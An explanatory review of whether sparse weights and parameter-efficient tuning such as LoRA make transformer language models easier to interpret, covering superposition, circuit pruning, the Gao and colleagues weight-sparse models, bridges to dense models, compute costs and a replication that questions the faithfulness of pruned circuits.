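# Whether sparse modelling and parameter-efficient tuning make large transformer models easier to interpret

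## What is restricted, and what counts as easier to interpret

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Training sets a transformer's behaviour by adjusting numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them, and nobody can tell just by reading them what the trained model will do or why. Interpretability research tries to explain this behaviour, and its mechanistic branch does so by studying the weights and the intermediate results they produce.

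Two kinds of restriction are reputed to make large transformer models easier to interpret. Sparsity means that most of the weights, the links between words, or the unit activations at any moment are zero. Parameter-efficient tuning adapts an already trained model by changing or adding only a small number of parameters. Engineers adopted it mainly to save memory and storage, so any gain in understanding would be a by-product.

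The claim that these restrictions make a model easier to interpret can mean several things: that the model has few parameters, or few new ones; that it does a given task with a small set of parts; that its individual units respond to things a person can name; or that an explanation of the model accurately describes what it computes. One of these can be true without the others, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence of another.

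### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and every layer adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a residual channel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, writes the stream as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

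Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head adds to the first token's stream. The other main component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. One matrix turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, and a nonlinear function acts on each entry (the simplest such function sets negative entries to zero). A second matrix then brings the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

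All of these steps use weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. In a dense model, nearly all of those weights are nonzero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, the numbers that pass through the network, differ with every input.

### Why dense models are hard to read

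A network would be fairly easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one feature, such as red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image models come close to this. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

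The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions by letting features share directions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

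The five directions of a pentagon overlap, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together and because the nonlinear function filters out small errors. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

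Elhage and colleagues hypothesise from this that the networks people train may be noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks. They also warn that it is very unclear which findings from toy models apply to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite Lecomte and colleagues' finding that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. A training method that removed superposition might therefore leave some polysemanticity behind.

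In the toy experiment, "sparse" describes data in which each feature is usually absent, but in a weight-sparse model it describes weight matrices in which most entries are zero.

There is also more reason to look for single meanings in MLP neurons than in the channels of an ordinary residual stream. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons apart from other directions in the same space. Nothing comparable sets the residual stream's channels apart. One could rotate the stream's axes and apply the reverse rotation to the matrices that read from it without changing the model's behaviour, but every channel would then represent something different.

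### Circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections among them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The parts are called nodes and the connections edges, but researchers have not agreed on how large a node should be. Many studies treat a whole attention head or a whole MLP layer as one node. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use much smaller nodes. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, and every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. By that count, the smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (one read, one neuron and one write) and two edges.

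Researchers test a circuit by ablation. They replace a part's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measure how the output changes. In a related method, activation patching, the replacement usually comes from running the model on an altered version of the same input, so the swap adds or removes one particular piece of information.

The most common way to find readable units in a dense model is to train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. The SAE approximates an activation vector h as Dz. D is a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as h has dimensions, and z is a list of coefficients, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. Many latents respond to one recognisable concept,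 even where the underlying neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated ones.

The drawback is that researchers must study the original model through a second one. Gao and colleagues object that circuits built from such units may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the original model's own mechanism, which is why they build sparsity into the model itself.

### The two intuitions

One argument for sparse weights is that they leave fewer routes to trace through a model. Suppose a researcher tries to explain why a unit fired by tracing its inputs back through three weight matrices, each with 4,096 inputs per unit. There are 4,096³ possible routes, or about 69 billion. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep roughly one weight in 1,000, which at this width would leave about four inputs per unit and 4³, or 64, routes. These counts ignore attention between tokens and the shortcuts through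 the residual stream, but the difference is so large that these details hardly matter.

The second part of the argument is that the restriction gives training some reason to represent each concept in its own place, because a neuron that can connect to only a few residual channels cannot easily spread a concept across many of them. And if a dense model really is an approximation of a larger sparse network, it seems sensible to train the sparse network directly instead of trying to recover it from the dense one.

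In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write that sparse weights make relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse but may not make individual neurons easier to interpret. One study they cover found that neurons in pruned networks were no more interpretable than before pruning. Another found no gain in interpretability from sparse attention.

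The intuition is that parameter-efficient tuning makes a model's changes easier to interpret because they can be separated from the original weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a trained weight matrix W and adds to it a learned product BA of two thin matrices. Subtracting BA recovers W, so these products account for every difference between the adapted model and the original, and only they need explaining. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the number of trained parameters could be as low as 0.01% of that total, and the file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At rank one, the addition to each matrix responds to a single direction in the input and changes the output along a single direction.

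In the phrase "a small change to a known model", "known" means only that the values of the original weights are available, which is far from understanding them. The effect of BA also passes through all the later layers, which are still dense. A change in one direction might activate a large mechanism that the original model already had. A correct explanation of how the change activates that mechanism would still leave the mechanism itself unexplained.

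### Five restrictions

The later comparisons depend on knowing exactly what is scarce in each case:

- With sparse weights, most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero for every input.
- With sparse attention links, each token draws on only a few other tokens in a given head, though the matrices that compute the links may be fully dense.
- With sparse activations or experts, only some neurons, or only some blocks of neurons, are active on a given token, and a different selection may be active on the next.
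- With sparse updates, tuning changes a small selection of the existing weights and leaves the others at their old values.
- With low-rank updates, of which LoRA is the standard example, tuning may change every weight in a matrix but only along a few independent directions.

A model can have sparse weights, links or activations. A sparse or low-rank update restricts only how tuning changes the model, so a dense model is still dense after either kind of update.

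Gao and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models are not weight-sparse, since almost all of their weights are nonzero. These models are often called sparse because they send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. A model can also combine several restrictions. The weight-sparse models in the same study allow only one in four activations to be nonzero at each node location, so a gain in readability may not come from the sparse weights alone.

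### Few trained numbers, many changed weights

A single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries, can show how much a low-rank update differs from a sparse one. A LoRA of rank r trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this formula with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. Suppose the sparse update may train as many numbers as the rank-8 LoRA does.

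| Update | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix | Entries that change | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | all | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% | generally all | 8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | generally all | 1 |
| Sparse update | 65,536 | 0.39% | 65,536 | 4,096 |

The fourth column follows from how matrices multiply. The entry of BA in row i and column j is a sum of eight products, each pairing a number from row i of B with a number from column j of A, and such a sum is zero only by coincidence. At rank one, the entry is a single product, which is zero only if one of its two factors is zero, so 8,192 trained numbers can change nearly 17 million weights. This causes a practical problem on phones, where switching between LoRA adapters that are already merged into the weights means rewriting the entire matrix. In *Sparse High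 Rank Adapters*, Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024) instead train only 1–2% of the existing weights.

The last column shows the opposite pattern, with LoRA more restricted than a sparse update. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) describes LoRA as tuning only a low-rank subspace of each weight matrix, which is a severe limit. The adapter has no effect on inputs perpendicular to all eight rows of A, and these inputs form a subspace of at least 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. A sparse update can affect every input direction by changing only the 4,096 diagonal entries.

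Training few parameters is therefore different from changing few weights. With a sparse update, a researcher can list the connections that changed. With a rank-8 LoRA, they can instead examine the eight latents through which its whole effect on a weight matrix must pass, though these latents are not unique because many different pairs of B and A give the same product.

### How studies measure understanding

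Researchers cannot measure understanding directly, so they use proxies. The main one for weight-sparse models is circuit size. Gao and colleagues remove nodes until they have the smallest circuit that still performs a task to a set standard, then count its edges. They acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy". A small circuit can consist of parts that nobody can describe, and counts from studies that define nodes differently cannot be compared.

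Concept selectivity is how well a single unit's activity matches a concept. To measure it with network dissection, a method from vision research, researchers run a network on images with labelled concepts and score the unit's activity against each label. Räuker and colleagues note that the result depends on the variety of the examples and the quality of the labels. A unit that matches "dog" perfectly may also respond to something that nobody labelled, and the match alone does not show that the model uses the unit to recognise dogs.

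Predefined labels cover only a small part of what appears in language, so many studies have a language model write the descriptions. The model receives the texts that activate a unit most strongly and proposes what they have in common. Researchers then test whether that description predicts the unit's activity on other text. If it does, they have described what activates the unit, but not how the unit affects the output.

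*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether individual weights are interpretable. The study counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, that rule alone would make 99.9% of the parameters interpretable. The share of nonzero weights with an explanation, which the study treats separately, is therefore more informative.

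Barez and colleagues define a circuit's necessity as the fraction of the model's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit, and its sufficiency as the fraction that remains when they ablate everything else. Both scores need to be compared with those for the same number of randomly chosen parts. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. High scores show where a computation happens, for the inputs tested and the replacement value chosen, but not how the parts perform it. A circuit can pass both tests and still misdescribe what the full model computes.

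A harder test of an explanation is to use it to predict behaviour on inputs that played no part in finding it. In one of their models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Because that average shrinks as the text grows, they expected the model to fail on long lists, and the full, unpruned model did. This is better evidence than a tidy diagram, but it is only one prediction, and any other explanation in which the signal fades with length would also fit this result.

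Tests with people come closest to the ordinary meaning of "easier to interpret". Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's output, or fix an error, when they have an explanation than when they don't. Such studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a specialist in the model's subject, or vice versa. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on single neurons, in which natural examples could help people predict a neuron's responses better than artificial inputs optimised to excite it. A simplified explanation can help people predict most outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism, so even a clear gain in prediction does not show that an explanation is true. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers more often show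 that their explanations are understandable than that they are faithful, and that the field therefore rewards persuasive explanations.

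## Training a transformer with most of its weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their weight-sparse models in November 2025. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the basic design as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

### How the training works

The models closely follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they are trained only on Python code. Two larger OpenAI models generated the training text, which consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python. The researchers hoped the simple code would make recognisable circuits appear in small models, but did not test this.

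Training differs from the usual procedure mainly by one extra operation. At each step AdamW, a standard optimiser, works out a change ΔW for every entry of a weight matrix W, including the entries that are currently zero. The procedure adds the change, keeps the k entries furthest from zero and resets all the others:

W ← top-k(W + ΔW)

Each update also changes the weights that were set to zero, so a removed connection can return if a single step moves its weight further from zero than the weakest weight still in use. The model therefore learns which connections to have as well as their strengths.

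The matrices start out dense. The permitted number of nonzero entries then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. This gradual decline helped only when the researchers also raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) as the number of connections fell. An older method, which puts a smooth penalty on the estimated number of nonzero weights, did slightly worse than the top-k rule at every level of sparsity.

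Several smaller design choices also affect how readable the models are. At each node location, the model keeps only the quarter of activations furthest from zero. The attention heads are only 16 channels wide, which reduces speed but seemed to the researchers to make the heads more monosemantic. They also replaced GPT-2's normalisation step, which shifts and rescales the residual stream, with one that only rescales it, so that a zero in the stream stays a zero. Any rotation of the stream's axes would fill the sparse weight matrices with nonzero entries, so these matrices and the new normalisation together give the residual channels a meaning that they lack in a dense model.

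One part of the model stays dense, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. It adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the token just before it. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but they are easy to interpret, and they record which tokens tend to follow which so that the sparse weights don't have to.

### Finding the smallest circuit

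To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

The search for the smallest circuit gives every node an on/off switch, and the setting of each switch is the same for all prompts and all tokens. A node that is switched off holds its average activation. Behind each switch is an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and the node is on when that number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

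task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Training normally works by asking how a slight change to each number would affect the loss, and with a switch the answer is nearly always "not at all". The method therefore uses a surrogate gradient: it computes the output with real switches, but calculates the adjustments as if each switch were a smooth curve.

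A second search then finds the number of nodes at which the circuit reaches a loss of exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Guessing between two equally likely answers would give a loss of 0.69. To tune the pruning, the researchers ran 256 jobs with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the early ones generally gave poor results. The final circuits were much smaller than those from a simpler method, which ranks nodes by an estimate of their effect on the loss and keeps the top ones.

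They also adjust the scale and offset of the pruned model's output scores before measuring the loss, because its probabilities are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is principled.

Holding the removed nodes at their average activations is a more demanding test than activation patching in at least one respect. The prompts for each task come in pairs, and in the set-or-string task both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching swaps activations between them, so it cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs that part to answer. Average activations don't preserve the name, so the circuit must include the part that copies it. In early experiments, patching gave good scores much more easily, but the circuits it found were unsatisfying on inspection.

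The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The model's performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, as far as this kind of ablation can measure.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

When pruned in this way, the weight-sparse models had circuits with roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary Python text). Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

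The figure probably overstates the sparse models' advantage somewhat. The search removes nodes, but the comparison counts edges, and in a dense model almost every remaining pair of neighbouring nodes is joined by an edge. Many of those edges may contribute almost nothing, but the search cannot remove them on their own. If two circuits are both fully connected, a 16-fold difference in edges means only about a four-fold difference in nodes. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

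When a model of a given size has fewer nonzero weights, its circuits are smaller but its pretraining loss is higher. Very small circuits are therefore not much of an achievement by themselves, since one can always get smaller circuits by accepting a worse model.

Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the trade-off between loss and circuit size, so a wider model can have a lower loss at the same circuit size. Doubling the width of a layer gives it twice as many neurons and four times as many possible connections. If the number of actual connections stays the same, each neuron has half as many on average. The model can then spread what it represents across more neurons, with less in each.

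The researchers also varied activation sparsity independently of weight sparsity. Some activation sparsity helped, but beyond a point it worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size. Activations became more concentrated in a few large values as the weights became sparser, so part of the activation sparsity seems to come from the weights. Weight sparsity appears to account for much of the benefit, although the best models combine both.

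Training for longer did not bring a similar gain. More training text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a better language model and smaller circuits, because longer training is the usual way to improve a model.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest example comes from the task with the quotation marks. Python lets a programmer write a string in single or double quotes, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for choosing it has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

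1. The token that opens the string activates one residual channel if it contains a single quote and another if it contains a double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these signals. One responds to either kind of quote, and the other takes opposite signs for the two kinds.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which copies the type of quote to the end of the string.
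4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing quote.

A programmer might well solve the problem the same way, by finding the quote that opened the string and repeating it. The explanation is also unusually detailed, down to individual neurons and single channels within a head, whereas many circuit studies describe only what a whole head does, such as attending to the earlier quote.

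The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges, including those that play no part in closing strings, so a researcher could go through every connection by hand. The residual channel that carries the quote type also keeps its meaning outside the task. Across ordinary training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say that they picked this channel as a good example and that not all channels are so clean.

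The four steps leave out the query because it appears to be constant in this task, since the final token always attends to a quote, whatever the text. To test this, the researchers fixed the query at a constant value throughout the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant query reproduces most of the query's effect, but about a sixth of the rise in loss remains, so the query presumably does something else in other contexts.

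### A circuit that counts brackets

Other tasks gave much less tidy results. In one, the model must close a row of a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the row sits inside another list. An early attention layer averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text and writes the result to residual channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth. A later attention layer uses this value to determine how many brackets the model outputs.

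The explanation uses six channels, but those channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The total is 1,500 edges, compared with 41 for the main components of the string circuit. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

To get a diagram that simple, they also had to edit the circuit by hand. An attention layer between the two steps mostly amplifies the depth signal, so they removed its contribution to the depth channel and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. They did something similar with the final MLP layer. Before removing the attention layer's contribution, they checked that it was nearly redundant. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they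 set it to zero. They warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide superposition if used freely.

Despite these omissions, the circuit predicted real mistakes besides the failure on long lists. If the model averages over everything that came before, brackets outside the list should count too. The researchers put a code comment containing brackets in front of a list that was not nested, and the model closed the list with two brackets. A signal that merely faded as the text grew would explain the failure on long lists but not this one, so the two failures together are better evidence for averaging than either alone.

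The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, so studying a sparse model led to a useful discovery about dense ones. This does not show that the dense models contain the same circuit. Attention computes weighted averages by design, and any transformer that estimates depth by averaging would have the same weakness, whatever the details of its circuit.

In the version of the set-or-string task where the variable is always called `current`, the result falls between the other two. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name reappears, a second head finds the copy and retrieves the type from the same place. The seven channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers call the computation only partly interpretable. OpenAI has publicly released the weights of the model behind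 the bracket and variable results as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so others can check these explanations. The model has about 0.4 billion parameters.

### Bridges to dense models

The language models people use today are mostly dense, so an explanation of a sparse model is of limited practical use unless it carries over to dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model to match an existing dense model layer by layer. A bridge connects each pair of corresponding layers, using two learned maps to translate dense activations into sparse ones and back.

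Training adds three objectives to next-token prediction. First, each translation must come close to the other model's actual activations. Second, when a bridge passes dense activations into the sparse model at some layer, the remaining sparse layers must produce the dense model's output. Third, when a bridge passes sparse activations into the dense model, the remaining dense layers must produce that same output. Training covers only combinations of layers that switch once from one model to the other. Ideally every combination would work, but a four-layer model already allows 16, and the number doubles with each further layer.

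The bridges let a researcher find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this twice with a four-layer dense model. In the first case, they gave the models a string in double quotes and set a quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for single quotes. The translated change steeply raised the probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quote.

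The second case concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, as one beginning `while True` should and `return True` should not. One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. When the researchers gave the models a `return` line and set this channel to its value for a `while` line, the dense model became more likely to add a colon. The effect was weaker than with the quotes, which suggests that the channel captures only part of how the dense model represents whether a line needs a colon.

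These two examples show that a direction found in the readable sparse model can be used to steer the dense one. They do not show that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and training had explicitly rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one. A change translated from the sparse model can also work because it pushes the dense model towards the right output, even if the dense model normally gets there by a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

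More broadly, they hope that sparse and dense transformers learn the same basic circuit patterns. As early evidence, they report that largely the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can have difficulty with the same tokens and still predict them in different ways.

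Comparing circuits is difficult because the result depends on how overlap is measured. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same top-k rule to train transformers of about 416 million parameters on short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They compared circuits from a dense model with those from one with 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits overlapped little when measured by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They overlapped much more when measured by the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

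In the sparsest of their models, 10% of the weights are nonzero, which is 100 times the share in a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000. The low overlap may not hold in a model that sparse. Still, a claim that a sparse model and a dense model "share a circuit" means little unless we know how the circuits were compared.

### What the sparse models leave unexplained

The weight-sparse models still contain polysemantic nodes, particularly in the circuits for harder tasks, where a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. This happens much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition may be useful to a model, in which case training will keep it. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels per layer while the largest sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

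Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing when they respond does not fully explain them. The researchers tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though results varied a lot. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test but had larger circuits, so two reasonable measures of interpretability, circuit size and performance with two-valued nodes, favoured different models. Some nodes that fail the test are still easy to understand. One in the bracket circuit has three levels of activity, for text outside a list, in a list, and in a list within a list.

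The researchers also acknowledge that holding nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test of faithfulness. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes elsewhere in the training text, and their circuits did much worse on it in early experiments. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but disputes that the circuits reflect what the full model computes.

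All 20 tasks are simple, and most of the computation in even these small models is still unexplained. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on a summary of the work by Gao and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He supposed that the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers have no firm answer. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to yield enormous circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand, and they acknowledge that some of what such models do may have no simple description.

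### The cost of sparse training

The largest practical obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for both training and use, as a dense model of comparable ability. Current hardware suits dense matrices far better than sparse ones. Graphics processors get most of their speed from special units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random through a matrix do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion.

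Training also requires computing an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that will end up at zero, to decide which ones to keep. AdamW stores running averages for all of them, and discarding most of these averages made the models noticeably worse. Because the models start dense and become sparse gradually, much of the training happens before there are many zeros to exploit.

Better software could recover part of this. Gao and colleagues found that below about 1% nonzero weights, the normally slower general-purpose units already outperform the specialised ones because they can skip the zeros. For the related case of sparse activations, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports training speedups of up to 24%, which is useful for an ordinary model but small next to a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues think no chip could run scattered connections as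 efficiently as dense blocks, because it would have to fetch and route every weight separately. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) this way.

They propose two more modest aims. The first is to train a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 and learn from it what to look for in larger models. The second is to build a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. Even the first aim is some way off. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe both this limit and the extra computing required as open problems in 2026.

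The obvious way to save money is to start from a dense model that somebody has already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product AB in which both factors are mostly zeros. The notation resembles that of LoRA, but these factors need not be thin, and they take the place of W, where LoRA's are an addition to it. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like any other node. Given a sample of activations h from the original model, the method looks for factors that minimise the average of

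‖hW − hAB‖²

with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. This makes the product most accurate for the inputs that the model actually meets.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, in this way. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss on ordinary text came to 3.90. They then trained the remaining nonzero entries a little further without adding new ones, which brought the loss down to 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training the sparse model used 2.9 billion.

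The saving applies to anyone who already has a dense model, but the figure of 20.6 million excludes the text used to train GPT-2. More importantly, only about 68% of the entries were zero in this experiment. The string and bracket circuits came from a method that can set 99.9% of entries to zero, and nobody has shown that a converted model could get close to that and still work. The sparse model in the comparison also had no limit on its activations, although Gao and colleagues found that a moderate limit helps.

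On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were roughly similar in size. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt its performance or even improved it, while the converted model's circuits passed this ablation test. Yan and colleagues also examined six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or names. The researchers caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or acts independently of the others.

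The method has also been applied to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, where it needed fewer edges than a transcoder, a separately trained sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. Only one matrix was replaced in that test, and the rest of the model stayed dense.

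## Independent tests of weight-sparse models

The string and bracket circuits look simple, but they come from pruned models, which might do a task differently from the full ones. Two studies from 2026 bear on this problem. Jacob Drori repeated the pruning on new models and compared the resulting circuits with the full models. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tried to explain single weights without pruning.

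### A replication on simple stories

Drori posted *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* in February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The replication uses four two-layer transformers, one dense and three weight-sparse, each trained on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories from the SimpleStories dataset. The dense model is 128 channels wide and has 1.4 million weights. The sparse models are 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide but have only 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, between one in 64 and one in 500 of their total.

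The three tasks are in ordinary English instead of code. In one, the model must choose "he" or "she" after a clause about a named character. In another, it must choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In the third, it must end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Drori's pruning follows the method of Gao and colleagues, except that it sets removed nodes to zero instead of holding them at their average activation. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter on the post found this surprising, having generally seen the opposite.

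On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, as in the original study. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes where Gao and colleagues counted edges, so the circuit sizes in the two studies are not comparable. The four models also have different numbers of nonzero weights, so this comparison is less controlled than the original.

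The circuits also looked readable. The punctuation circuit, for example, detects questions by word order. One node is positive on words such as "why", "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns, and an attention head gives more weight to earlier tokens. The question word therefore outweighs the pronoun in "do you", and the pronoun outweighs the question word in "you do".

This description is based on activations in the pruned model, where everything outside the circuit is zero. Drori then looked for signs that such circuits misrepresent the full model and found four.

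### Circuits that the full model does not use

For one test, Drori replaced the correct answers in a pronoun task with nonsense. The model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The expected text would then read "when leo went to the woods, is", which no sensible model of English would write. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. It needed only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

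This is possible because choosing which nodes to remove is a kind of training. A model with 10,000 nodes has roughly 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30, and the search looks for one that gives the required answers, whether or not the full model gives them. Drori cites earlier work on vision models in which similar searches got good results from untrained networks with random weights. The real task needed a smaller circuit than the nonsense one, which is somewhat reassuring. But if 30 nodes are enough to produce a behaviour the model doesn't have, finding a 30-node circuit for a real behaviour is weak evidence about how the model produces it.

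One circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" also leaves out an important step in which the full model locates the name. In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit can still do the task because the head's value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over the whole sentence still carries the name's gender.

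Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. In the pruned circuit for "him" and "her", one node is negative on female names, but in the full model the same node is positive on male names. This change may be fairly harmless. Suppose the node receives +1 from every name and −1 from female names, so it is 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If pruning removes the first input, the node becomes 0 for male names and −1 for female names, which still separates the two.

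In two other, more serious cases, a node cannot be doing in the full model what it does in the circuit. The first, a later node from a circuit for the same task, lowers the score of "him" when the first name is female, but in the full model its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. The second, from a punctuation circuit, is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

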